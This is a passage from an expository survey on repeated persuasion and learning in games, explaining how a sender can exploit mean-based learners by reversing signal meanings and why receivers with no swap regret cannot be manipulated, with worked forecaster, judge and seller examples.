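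The guarantee for receivers with a list of candidates also requires all the possible senders to use the same set of recommendations. Otherwise, a candidate that the record has made very unlikely, but has not ruled out, might still send a recommendation that the receiver should not follow, and the test would fail. Zhang and Li take the sender's policy as given and do not explain why a sender would adopt it. They also assume that the sender still uses the policy behind the records when the receiver decides. This excludes a sender who builds up a good record and then changes what its signals mean.

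## How a sender gains by changing what its signals mean

A sender facing a mean-based learner can establish a meaning for each signal, then reverse those meanings and benefit until the receiver adapts. This benefit can last for much of the game.

### A leader who changes course

The idea comes from repeated games without signals. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a leader who plays the same game many times against a follower who learns. It builds on work by Braverman and colleagues, who found that a seller could profit in a similar way from a buyer with private values. In the 2019 paper's example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left, Middle or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell, and ε is a small positive number.

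| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the follower plays Right. If it commits to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, it cannot earn more than 0. A follower who expects Bottom more than half the time chooses Middle, which earns the leader −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whatever the follower does.

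Against a mean-based learner, the leader can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The follower soon settles on Left, and the leader earns about 0 per round. After 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, the running total for Left is slightly above zero, the total for Right is zero, and the total for Middle is −5,000. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and quickly falls behind Right. Middle gains a point per round but takes all 5,000 remaining rounds to get back to zero. The follower therefore plays Right for nearly the whole second half. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

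In the second half, the follower gets 0 per round with Right when it could have earned 1 with Middle. It avoids Middle because its record still contains 5,000 rounds in which Middle would have been a mistake. Deng and colleagues point out that the same plan works against every mean-based learner. The leader does not need to know the exact learning rule or watch what the follower does.

Lin and Chen turn this into a persuasion problem by replacing Top and Bottom with two equally likely states, A and B. In the first half, the sender sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and in the second half it does the opposite. After signal 1, the receiver behaves like the follower above. It learns to play Left, drops it soon after the swap, and then plays Right almost to the end. In those Right rounds the state is always B, and the sender earns 2. Because the sender cannot choose the state,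 these rounds make up only about a quarter of the game. The sender therefore averages about 1/2 per round, compared with a persuasion value of 0.

After signal 2, the receiver plays Middle throughout, and the sender earns nothing. (Lin and Chen's printed table gives the sender −2 for Middle in state A, which would wipe out its gain, but their calculation uses 0. Even with −2, the sender could avoid the loss by using a new, third signal for state A in the second half, because the receiver would soon learn to answer it with Left.)

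### A forecaster who swaps its forecasts

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which the sender is a forecaster and there are four actions. Each day's state can be thought of as dry or rainy. The sender's payoff again comes first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2, 8 | 0, 7 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Rain | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

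Action 1 is a bold bet on dry weather, action 2 a hedged bet on dry weather, action 3 a hedged bet on rain, and action 4 a bold bet on rain. The receiver does best with action 1 when the chance of rain is below 25%, action 2 between 25% and 50%, action 3 between 50% and 75%, and action 4 above 75%. The sender earns 2 from a bold bet whatever the weather, 4 from a hedged bet that turns out wrong, and nothing from a hedged bet that turns out right.

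A Bayesian receiver never gives the sender more than 2 on average. If the chance of rain is r, action 2 earns the sender 4r, but the receiver takes it only when r is at most one half. Action 3 earns the sender 4(1 − r), but the receiver takes it only when r is at least one half. The sender can get 2 by giving no information, because every action earns it 2 at a 50% chance of rain, so the persuasion value is 2.

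Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The chance of rain is therefore 20% after a dry day and 80% after a rainy one, and dry and rainy days are equally common in the long run. The sender knows each day's chance of rain, but not whether it will rain.

In the first half of the game, the sender truthfully announces "low" when the chance of rain is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. The receiver learns to take action 1 after "low" and action 4 after "high", and the sender earns 2 per round.

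In the second half the sender swaps the two forecasts, so that "low" now means an 80% chance of rain. When a fraction x of the second half has passed, the share of rainy days in the receiver's record for "low" is

(0.2 + 0.8x) / (1 + x).

Action 2 overtakes action 1 when this share reaches 0.25, which happens at x = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. The share then climbs to 0.5 at the very end, so action 2 keeps the lead for the remaining 10/11 of the second half. It rains on 80% of those days, and the sender earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 per round. After "high" the same thing happens in mirror image, with the receiver moving from action 4 to action 3. The sender's average in the second half is

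(1/11) × 2 + (10/11) × 3.2 = 34/11 ≈ 3.09,

and its average over the whole game is (2 + 34/11)/2 = 28/11, or about 2.55.

The sender gains because the receiver takes action 2 on days when the chance of rain is 80%, although action 2 is a good choice only when that chance is between 25% and 50%. The rate of rain in the record is in that range because the record mixes these days with earlier ones on which the receiver took action 1. If the receiver had taken each action just as often but in random order, the sender would have earned exactly 2.

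The prosecutor could not profit in this way from the judge's slowness, because she has only two verdicts. He would need her to have a third option that she would switch to based on earlier cases in which she chose something else. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a leader cannot do better than its best fixed strategy against a no-regret learner with only two actions.

### What the receiver loses

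The receiver's earnings come from the same payoffs. The table follows what happens after "low", and the figures for "high" are identical.

| Part of the game | Share of rounds | Chance of rain | Receiver's action | Sender earns | Receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1/2 | 20% | 1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Second half, before the switch | 1/22 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Second half, after the switch | 5/11 | 80% | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
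| Whole game | 1 | 50% | | 2.55 | 5.0 |

Over the whole game, it rained on half of the days the sender called "low" and half of the days it called "high". At that rate, actions 2 and 3 each earn the receiver 5, and the bold bets earn 4. The best fixed response to each forecast would therefore have earned 5. The receiver also earned 5, so its regret is zero.

While action 1 leads, the receiver's earnings grow at the same rate as the running total for action 1. At the switch, actions 1 and 2 have equal totals, and from then on the receiver's earnings grow with the total for action 2. Apart from a little hesitation at the start and around the switch, the receiver has always earned as much as the best action so far, so it would never notice a problem by tracking its regret.

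The receiver would also have earned 5 by ignoring the forecasts, and would have earned 6.4 if they had been truthful throughout, so the swap removed all the value the forecasts had for it. It cannot lose more than that in the long run, because ignoring the sender is one of the fixed responses against which regret is measured.

The loss does count toward the receiver's swap regret. On the days when the receiver took action 2 after "low", or action 3 after "high", the matching bold bet would have earned it 6.4 instead of 3.8. These days make up 5/11 of the game, so the receiver's swap regret is 2.6 × 5/11, or about 1.18 per round. The receiver could not have gained by replacing its bold bets, because it rained on exactly a quarter of the days when the receiver took action 1 after "low", and actions 1 and 2 do equally well when the chance of rain is 25%. If a receiver has no swap regret, the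 sender can't make a lasting gain of this kind.

The receiver in this example could also have protected itself by using the weather it sees each day. It could have sorted its records by the previous day's weather instead of by the forecast, and earned 6.4 without the sender. But if the sender had a private source that gave the same 20% and 80% chances, it would earn just as much, and the receiver would have no other information to use.

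A better-informed sender can gain more. If it knew each day's weather for certain, "low" would always mean dry in the first half and always rain in the second. The receiver would switch to action 2 a third of the way through the second half, and the sender would earn 4 per round from then on. The sender's average over the game would be 8/3, or about 2.67, while the persuasion value would still be 2. The receiver would again earn 5, although it would now earn 8 from honest forecasts.

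### The best plan for the sender

Deng and colleagues treat the search for the best plan as a problem of steering a point. The point starts at the origin, and its coordinates are the running totals of the follower's N actions. Whatever the leader plays moves the point in a particular direction, and the follower takes the action with the largest current total. The leader looks for the path with the highest average payoff. In the forecasting example, the path after "low" crosses the region where action 1 has the largest total, then the region where action 2 does, and ends on the border with action 3's region.

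They show that the value of the best path is also the most that a leader with a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against all mean-based learners. They conjecture that a best path either takes at most N straight steps or repeats a pattern of at most N steps, possibly on a larger and larger scale. They leave open how to find one. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that the leader's problem is computationally hard in general-sum games, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The result holds for every fixed deterministic learner that satisfies a quantitative version of the mean-based condition. It concerns the hardest games, so a sender in a small problem such as the forecasting example can still work out a profitable plan by hand.

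An upper limit on the sender's payoff is easier to calculate. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) find the highest payoff a leader could get while the follower has no regret. The same reasoning works for the forecaster. The receiver must average at least 5 a day, since it could earn that by ignoring the forecasts. It earns 3.8 on days when the sender gets 3.2, and at most 6.4 on days when the sender gets 2. To average 5, it needs at least 6 days of the second kind in every 13. The sender can therefore average at most (6 × 2 + 7 × 3.2)/13, or about 2.65, and the simple swap already earns it 2.55.

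In other games the leader can fall far short of the limit. Brown and colleagues show that one no-regret learner always lets the leader reach it, but they had to design that learner for the purpose. They also give games in which the limit is above the leader's best fixed payoff, but no strategy beats that payoff against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader cannot gain against any no-regret learner when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Any gain would come out of earnings that the learner's low regret guarantees.

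### What the sender has to know

To exploit the receiver, a sender needs to know that the receiver is mean-based and roughly how long the game will last, neither of which it needs to know for a fixed scheme.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the details of the receiver's learning rule. Its plan works against both multiplicative weights and EXP3, so it works even if the receiver never finds out what its other actions would have earned. In this example, the forecaster also loses little if it is wrong about the type of learner. A receiver who adapts quickly to the swap moves to the right bold bet, and the forecaster earns 2 as before.

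The forecaster can lose more by swapping at the wrong time. If it swaps after 60% of the game instead of half, it earns 2.41. If it swaps after 40%, it earns 2.20, and after 30% only 1.85, less than it would earn by saying nothing useful. An early swap is worse because the recorded frequency of rain after "low" passes 50% before the game ends. The receiver then moves to action 3, a hedged bet on rain, and the forecaster earns only 0.8 per round.

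A sender who tracks the record can limit this damage. When the record for each forecast reaches 50%, the sender can start choosing its forecasts at random, and from then on it earns 2 whatever the receiver does. After a swap at 30%, that would bring its average to about 2.33. The sender could also start again with two forecasts it has never used. The receiver keeps a separate record for each signal, so its experience with "low" and "high" would not make it suspicious of the new ones.

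### How long exploitation takes

The figure of 2.55 applies to a very long game. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation gives the forecaster about 2.27 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 2.50 per round over a million, against a receiver who uses multiplicative weights at the learning rate Hartline recommends.

The sender earns less in the shorter game because actions 1 and 2 are hard for the receiver to tell apart while the sender is truthful. After "low", action 1 earns the receiver 6.4 and action 2 earns 6.2. Halfway through the 10,000 rounds, the receiver still takes action 1 only about 74% of the time. When it takes action 2, the sender's expected payoff is 0.8 rather than 2. The sender averages about 1.6 in the first half, which is less than the persuasion value, and about 2.9 in the second, so it has to be patient and confident that the game will not stop early.

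All of this assumes that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs. If it has to discover them through play, it may need far longer. Brown and colleagues study a leader who knows only its own payoffs and wants to find its best fixed strategy. They construct games with M leader actions in which this takes a number of rounds exponential in M against a particular mean-based learner, but only polynomial in M against any learner with no swap regret.

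In these games the follower has safe actions that do reasonably well against several leader actions and earn the leader nothing. A mean-based follower gives up the safe actions only when a single leader action dominates the whole record of the leader's play. To find out how the follower responds to a new action, the leader must therefore play it long enough to outweigh all its earlier play. If each test has to be as long as all the earlier ones combined, 20 tests take about half a million times as long as one.

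This result is about finding the best fixed strategy, so it does not mean that the swap itself takes exponentially long. It does make exploitation less of a threat when the sender doesn't initially know what the receiver wants. However, the games have no signals, and a sender with many unused signals might run each test with one the receiver has not seen before.

### Receivers who discount old experience

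The forecaster's plan depends on the receiver's long memory, so forgetting is a natural defence. Suppose that each time the receiver hears "low", it reduces the weight of every earlier "low" day in its record by 0.1%. Its memory then effectively covers about the last 1,000 such days, however long the game lasts.

After the swap, this receiver takes action 1 on about 87 more "low" days and action 2 on the next 606. The sender earns 1.2 points more than the persuasion value on each of those 606 days, about 727 in total. If the sender continues, the receiver takes action 3 on the next 1,792 "low" days, when the sender loses about 2,150 points, and then settles on action 4, the right answer. The sender can avoid this loss by making its forecasts random as soon as the record reaches 50%. But gaining 727 points on each of the two forecasts raises its average over a million rounds by less than 0.002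 points per round.

The sender also can't gain by repeating the trick with the same forecasts. To make "low" mean dry weather again, it has to be truthful while the receiver is still taking action 2. It loses about 2,150 for each forecast by doing this, roughly three times the gain from the next swap. With a full memory, by contrast, the sender's gain grows in proportion to the length of the game.

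Brown and colleagues discuss a related class of learners, which have low regret over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game. One example is online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the learner's probabilities a little after each round. The forecaster's plan fails against such a receiver. In the second half alone, the best fixed responses would have earned 6.4, while the exploited receiver earned 3.6. A receiver with low regret over that half must find the right bold bets soon after the swap. This rules out long phases like those described here, but not necessarily every plan with shorter cycles.

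The receiver with a memory of 1,000 days never learns the chance of rain exactly, even from an honest sender. Its estimate of a 20% chance always has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, whereas the error of a receiver who remembers everything shrinks towards zero. A sender who uses a fixed scheme must therefore always keep a margin between the posteriors it induces and the points where the receiver is indifferent.

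A short memory also makes the receiver easier to study. The exponential delay disappears against learners with low regret over every stretch of rounds, because the sender can see how they respond to something new without first outweighing their whole history. *Responding to Promises* (2024) finds the same pattern for a leader who is learning how to treat followers with memory. If the followers remember the leader's last B decisions, the leader's total regret over H rounds grows at most in proportion to √(BH), so a memory 100 times as long makes this bound ten times as large. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) likewise treats the fact that mean-based agents forget slowly as an obstacle to learning about them.

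If the receiver's memory is very short, the sender may even be able to compute its best plan exactly. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a method for games without signals, against a learner who remembers only the opponent's last m actions. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but each additional action the learner remembers multiplies it by the number of actions available to the opponent. If the opponent has two actions, increasing the learner's memory from 10 to 30 makes the calculation take about a million times as long.

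## Why a receiver with no swap regret cannot be exploited

Reversing the signals pays off for a sender when the receiver keeps choosing an action that looks good on the whole record but is wrong for the rounds in which the receiver takes it. A receiver with no swap regret cannot go on making this mistake. Lin and Chen prove that if the receiver's swap regret per round is at most δ, the sender earns at most

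U* + Cδ

per round, where C does not depend on the number of rounds. The sender may know the learning rule, see the receiver's response before it chooses each scheme, and change the scheme as often as it likes. In persuasion problems the bound holds with C = 2B(1 + 2/p₀)/G, provided that δ is below Gp₀/2. As in the guarantee for fixed schemes, B is the sender's largest possible gain or loss, p₀ the prior probability of the rarest state, and G the margin by which every action is best at some belief. The receiver must also have no private information.

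### Sorting the rounds by signal and action

The proof turns the whole game, however complicated, into a single round with a fixed scheme.

1. Sort the T rounds into groups, one for each pair of a signal and the action the receiver took after it. Payoffs depend only on the state and the action, so both parties' totals depend only on how often each state occurs in each group. The order of the rounds no longer matters.
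2. Treat each pair as a signal in a hypothetical one-round game. In each state, the hypothetical scheme sends a pair as often as that pair occurred in that state in the real game. This is a valid scheme because chance drew every state from the prior, so the posteriors of the groups average to the prior whatever the sender did.
3. Suppose that the receiver in the hypothetical game always takes the action named in the pair. Both parties then earn exactly what they earned per round in the real game.
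4. A best response to the hypothetical scheme assigns an action to each pair. Swap regret compares the receiver with exactly these plans, so taking the named action is within δ of the best response.

If δ is zero, the receiver responds to the hypothetical scheme as a Bayesian receiver would, and the sender earns at most U*.

If δ is positive, Lin and Chen adjust the hypothetical scheme slightly. If a group's named action gives the receiver ℓ less than the best action would, they move the group's posterior a fraction ℓ/(G + ℓ) of the way towards a belief at which the named action is best by at least G. The advantage at that belief offsets the loss, so the named action becomes optimal. As with fixed schemes, a rarely used extra signal brings the average posterior back to the prior. A Bayesian receiver would follow the adjusted scheme, so the sender gets at most U* from it. The losses average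 at most δ, so the posteriors move at most a fraction δ/G of the way on average. The sender therefore got at most a multiple of δ more from the original scheme than from the adjusted one.

The example of the forecaster who swapped "low" and "high" halfway through the game shows why the groups matter. Sorting the rounds of that game by forecast and action gives four groups.

| Forecast and action | Share of rounds | Rainy days | Best action | Receiver's loss per round |
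|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low", action 1 | 3/11 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| "low", action 2 | 5/22 | 80% | 4 | 2.6 |
| "high", action 4 | 3/11 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 0 |
| "high", action 3 | 5/22 | 20% | 1 | 2.6 |

Ordinary regret merges the two "low" groups, which hides the mistake in the second row. Swap regret keeps them apart.

In this game, if the receiver takes action 2 when the chance of rain, r, is above one half, the sender earns 4r − 2 more than the persuasion value of 2. The receiver loses at least 8r − 4, twice as much. Action 3 works the same way in reverse, and actions 1 and 4 always earn the sender 2. The sender's average is therefore at most 2 plus half the receiver's swap regret per round.

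### The judge's ceiling

Suppose that the judge who can only convict or acquit has swap regret of 0.01 per round. Let g be the share of all cases in which she convicts a guilty defendant, and i the share in which she convicts an innocent one. If she had acquitted every time she convicted, her payoff would have changed by i − g, so i − g is at most 0.01. The prosecutor's payoff is

g + i ≤ 2g + 0.01 ≤ 2 × 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.61,

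because only 30% of defendants are guilty. Lin and Chen's general formula gives a looser ceiling of about 0.75.

With one fixed scheme, the prosecutor can secure 0.455 against such a judge. This is 0.145 below U*, while 0.61 is only 0.01 above it, so he can lose far more from her errors than he can gain.

The difference arises because the judge's two kinds of error lower her payoff by different amounts. The prosecutor already gets 60 convictions in every 100 cases, 30 of them of innocent people. Any further conviction would be of another innocent person and would lower the judge's payoff by a full point, so a judge who can lose only 0.01 per round can give him just one more per 100 cases. Acquitting when he says "guilty" lowers her payoff much less, because she is close to indifferent then. His possible gain is therefore proportional to δ, while his possible loss is proportional to √δ. At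 δ = 0.0001, his conviction rate can range from 0.585 to 0.6001.

As swap regret goes to zero, both ends of the range approach U*. The sender then does as well against a receiver who started out knowing neither the prior nor the scheme as against a Bayesian receiver. Lin and Chen take this as support for the view in economics that equilibria result from repeated interaction between learning players. Ordinary persuasion still works on the judge, though, and leaves her no better off than if she had ignored the prosecutor.

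### Receivers with two actions

A receiver with only two actions does not need a special learning rule. Deng and colleagues prove this for games without signals, and their argument also applies to the rounds that follow any one signal.

Ordinary regret covers changing every conviction to an acquittal and changing every acquittal to a conviction. The only other replacement makes both changes at once, and its gain is the sum of their gains. Swap regret is therefore at most twice ordinary regret, so if her regret on a signal vanishes, her swap regret on it does too.

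The judge's regret has to vanish for each signal separately, because a low total can hide large losses on one signal. Suppose she hears signal A in 60 cases out of 100. The first 30 defendants are guilty and the next 30 innocent, and she gets every verdict right, 30 more than if she had always convicted or always acquitted. She hears signal B in the other 40 cases. All 40 defendants are innocent, but she convicts 30 of them, so she gets 30 fewer verdicts right than if she had always acquitted. Her gains on A offset her losses on B, so her total regret is zero. Her swap regret is 30, because she would have got 30 more verdicts right by acquitting whenever she convicted after signal B. A judge who runs a separate no-regret rule for each signal avoids this problem.

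Even so, the prosecutor gets only 60 convictions in this example, no more than U*. With two actions, low total regret is enough to limit the sender. The plans that total regret covers include always acquitting and always convicting, and the proof above also works if we sort the rounds by verdict alone. The judge needs low regret on each signal to avoid mistakes of her own, like the 30 wrongful convictions after signal B.

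### Learners with high swap regret

Low swap regret is also necessary for a learner to be safe in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learner has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader can earn R/2 more than with its best fixed strategy. Their theorem is about games without signals, in which the leader chooses its own action each round.

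The construction takes the follower's payoffs from a sequence on which the follower did badly. The leader's payoff in each round is half of what the follower would have gained by making the replacement used to calculate its swap regret. If the leader uses a fixed strategy, a follower who responds optimally cannot gain from any replacement, so the leader earns at most zero. But if the leader reproduces the bad sequence, it earns half of the follower's swap regret.

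The judge who could also adjourn followed the running totals through 3,000 guilty defendants and then 3,000 innocent ones, and she adjourned 2,000 times when she should have acquitted. Suppose an opponent decides whether each defendant is guilty. When the judge adjourns, the opponent earns 1/2 if the defendant is innocent and loses 1/2 if the defendant is guilty. Otherwise it earns nothing. If the mix of defendants is fixed and the judge knows it, she adjourns only if at least half of them are guilty, so the opponent can't profit. But against the judge who follows the running totals, the opponent earns 1,000 by presenting the 3,000 guilty defendants first, which is half of her swap regret.

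Few real opponents have payoffs like these, and a sender in a persuasion problem cannot choose the state. High swap regret therefore makes a learner exploitable in some game, but not necessarily in the one it is playing. Together, the theorem and Deng and colleagues' upper bound give an exact test for ordinary two-player games, in which each side picks from a list of actions and has no private information. An opponent in such a game cannot manipulate a learner if and only if the learner's swap regret vanishes (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*).

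### What the learner offers its opponent

A learner who cannot be manipulated does not always earn the most. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules for a learner who knows their own payoffs but not their opponent's. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run against every opponent, and significantly more against at least one. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

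One way to compare rules is by what each allows an opponent to achieve. A rule's "menu" is the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent could bring about, and all averages of these. The opponent in effect picks the item it likes best. In Deng and colleagues' game, for example, the menu of a mean-based follower includes an outcome with (Top, Left) in half the rounds and (Bottom, Right) in the other half, which earns the leader 1 per round. The menu of a follower with no swap regret excludes this outcome because that follower would replace Right with Middle.

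Every rule with no swap regret has the same menu, even though the rules can work very differently. An opponent who cares only about long-run payoffs is therefore indifferent among them. The menu of any other no-regret rule contains this menu and may be larger.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every rule with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal. They also find large classes of games in which some other rule dominates multiplicative weights and the other standard rules in its family, known as Follow the Regularized Leader.

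However, infinitely many other rules are also Pareto-optimal, and in many cases the rule that dominates multiplicative weights has swap regret. A longer menu can help the learner if the opponent picks an item that suits both of them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a rule its opponent can manipulate.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) show in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* that a learner who knows how likely each of several possible opponents is can efficiently compute the no-regret rule that earns it the most on average. Under this rule, the learner offers each type of opponent a particular outcome and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. For a learner without this information, a no-swap-regret rule is the more cautious choice because it gives the opponent the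 fewest options of any no-regret rule.

### Building a receiver with no swap regret

Blum and Mansour build a no-swap-regret rule by running one ordinary no-regret rule, here called a component, for each of the receiver's k actions. In Hartline's presentation, each round works as follows.

1. Every component proposes a probability for each action.
2. The receiver picks a component at random and follows its proposal. It sets the probabilities of picking the components so that it picks each one exactly as often as it takes the matching action.
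3. The receiver then updates every component with the payoffs of all the actions, scaled down by the probability with which it picked that component.

Suppose the judge's "convict" component proposes convicting with probability 0.9, and her "acquit" component proposes convicting with probability 0.3. If she picks the "convict" component with probability c, she convicts with probability 0.9c + 0.3(1 − c). This equals c when c = 0.75, so she picks the "convict" component and convicts with the same probability. With more actions, she finds the matching probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, which always has a solution.

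The method works because of the matching in step 2, which turns the record of the "convict" component into a record of the rounds in which the judge convicted, weighted by how likely she was to convict. Because the component has low regret, no single substitute for "convict" would have done much better in those rounds, and the same is true of every other action. If each component has regret of at most r per round, adding them up gives the receiver swap regret of at most kr.

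Hartline explains that a receiver with no swap regret escapes the reversal because it starts collecting fresh data when it changes its action. In the forecasting game, the reversal leads it to move from action 1 to action 2 after "low", as a mean-based receiver does. But the component for action 2 has hardly any old data, and almost all its new data comes from days with an 80% chance of rain. That component soon proposes action 4, the correct bet. In a very long game, the sender earns about 2 per round instead of 2.55, and the receiver earns about 6.2 instead of 5.

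### How many rounds it takes

Lin and Chen's receiver handles several signals by running a separate copy of the whole rule for each one. The table gives upper bounds on regret per round for k actions, S signals and T rounds, where h is the largest payoff. The full-feedback row extends Hartline's bounds for a single signal. The bandit row comes from Lin and Chen and applies to payoffs of at most 1.

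| Feedback | Ordinary regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2h√(S ln k / T) | 2h√(S k ln k / T) |
| Bandit | of order √(Sk/T) | of order k√(S/T) |

The number of rounds needed to reach a given level of regret is proportional to the number of signals. Avoiding swap regret takes about k times as many rounds as avoiding ordinary regret. An investor choosing among twenty funds would need about twenty times as much experience for the same guarantee. Blum and Mansour give versions of their method for both kinds of feedback.

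*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a different method for very large sets of actions, including some infinite ones. With N actions, the method brings swap regret down to ε in roughly (log N)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. For a fixed ε, this grows much more slowly with N than the number of rounds Blum and Mansour's method needs, but it rises very steeply as ε shrinks.

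The number of signals must be limited, or the sender can keep the receiver from learning. Suppose only 20% of defendants are guilty, so U* is 0.4, and the prosecutor uses a new phrase in every case. A judge who starts multiplicative weights afresh for each phrase convicts half the time, so the prosecutor earns 0.5, which is more than U*. The judge can prevent this by keeping separate records for a limited number of phrases and treating all others as a single signal.

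These bounds give little protection in short games. The forecasting example has four actions, two signals and payoffs of up to 8. After 10,000 rounds of full feedback, the bound on swap regret is about 0.53 per round, which limits the sender to 2.27. That is no lower than the sender's estimated payoff against a receiver who used multiplicative weights for the same number of rounds. After a million rounds, the limit is about 2.03, compared with about 2.50 against multiplicative weights. A receiver may well do better than its bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

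Protection can also take a long time if the receiver has little at stake. Hartline gives an example in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff is listed first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only if it plays Up and the follower plays Left. A follower who knows that the leader might play Up always chooses Right, so the leader's best fixed strategy earns 0. But a follower who plays Left against Up loses only ε. If the follower's swap regret is r per round, the leader can earn up to r/ε, so the constant C is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, swap regret of 0.01 per round is enough for the leader to earn the full 1.

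Suppose the follower uses multiplicative weights, with a learning rate suited to payoffs of up to 1, and the leader always plays Up. Right gains a lead of only 0.01 per round, so the follower is slow to prefer it. The leader averages about 0.40 per round over 10,000 rounds and still about 0.08 over a million. The follower would learn much faster with a learning rate suited to payoffs of up to 0.01. It can use that rate only if it knows in advance how little is at stake and does not use the same rule for decisions that matter more.

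Lin and Chen's formula does not cover this game, because Left is never strictly better for the follower than Right, but Hartline's proof does. It considers the most the leader could earn, with a fixed strategy, from a follower who loses at most r by playing a given action. This amount is the solution to a linear programme, so it rises in connected straight segments as r grows and cannot jump above the leader's best fixed payoff when r becomes positive. Some finite C therefore always exists. A weakly dominated action can destroy the sender's guarantee of earning close to U*, but the limit on what the sender earns from a receiver with no swap regret still holds.

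## Receivers with private information, and several receivers at once

The upper bound for receivers with no swap regret assumes a single receiver with no private information. But many receivers know something the sender does not. A buyer knows how much she wants a product, and a judge may have read a file the prosecutor has not seen. Game theorists call this private information the receiver's type.

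### Selling to a buyer with private values

Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. The buyer's value for the item is random and new each round, and only she sees it. She learns from experience how to bid, keeping a separate record for each value.

In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to her in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. Its average value is 1/2, which is the most any seller could collect per round. A seller that never changes its price collects at most 1/4 per round, which it can do by charging 1/4 and always selling, charging 1/2 and selling half the time, or charging 1 and selling a quarter of the time.

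Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. A mean-based buyer keeps buying until her running total for buying, at her current value, falls to zero.

| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Her gain per round while the item is free | Her loss per round at a price of 1 | When she stops buying | Seller's revenue, averaged over the game |
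|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | after 2/3 of the game | 1/12 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | never | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | never | 1/8 |

The seller averages 1/3 per round. When the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer, she loses in the second half of the game everything she gained in the first. Her total is zero, the same as if she had never bought, so she has no regret.

Braverman and colleagues show that a seller who offers more options can get almost all of the 1/2. Each option is free at first and later costs more than the item is worth to the buyer. The seller times these changes so that the buyer purchases in every round, whatever her value, and ends up with almost no net gain. The seller can fix the plan in advance, and the same one works for every distribution of values.

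The plan relies on a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth to her. If she never does, the seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price over time. In the example, it could accept bids of 1/2 throughout and bids of 1/4 only after the first third of the game, which earns it 7/24, or about 0.29. When the item is worth 1 to her, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because although bidding 1/4 would save her money in every round after the first third, her total gain from it would catch up with her total gain from bidding 1/2 only in the last round.

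This milder scheme can earn far less than full extraction. Braverman and colleagues give a family of distributions, with values up to H, for which the best fixed price earns 1 and the average value is ln H. For these distributions, the most a seller can get from a buyer who never overbids grows only in proportion to ln ln H.

### Why learning separately for each type fails

In the example with free items, the buyer has only two choices at each value, so if she has no regret at that value, she has no swap regret either. She would gain nothing by running Blum and Mansour's rule separately for each value.

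Mansour and colleagues prove the point with two equally likely values, 1/4 and 1/2. The best fixed price again earns the seller 1/4, and half a game of free items followed by a price of 1 again earns it 1/3. (Their proof gives 3/8, because it has the buyer with the lower value stop after three-quarters of the game instead of two-thirds.)

The buyer fails to use what her behaviour at a low value reveals about prices. When her value is 1/4, she stops buying after two-thirds of the game, which shows that prices are high in the last third. Her record for a value of 1/2 contains no such change. In the rounds when her value was 1/2, she would have averaged 1/6 instead of zero if she had copied her low-value behaviour.

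Braverman and colleagues use this observation to design an improved buyer, who has an extra option for each lower value, which is to act as she would if that were her value. She has no regret about these options either. The seller then cannot earn more in the long run than it would with its best fixed price. Because the buyer never wishes that she had acted on a lower value, her average purchases and payments meet the conditions of a truthful auction, in which no buyer prefers to report a value other than her own. No truthful auction with one buyer earns more than the best fixed price.

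The same weakness appears in persuasion. Suppose the price is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the buyer learns it only after deciding whether to buy. The seller sees the price beforehand and can only send a signal about it. The buyer's value is 1/4 or 1/2, with equal probability.

If a signal leaves the probability of a high price at q, the buyer purchases at both values when q is at most 1/4, and only at the higher value when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller earns q in the first case and q/2 in the second, so it never earns more than 1/4. It can earn 1/4 by saying nothing, so U* = 1/4.

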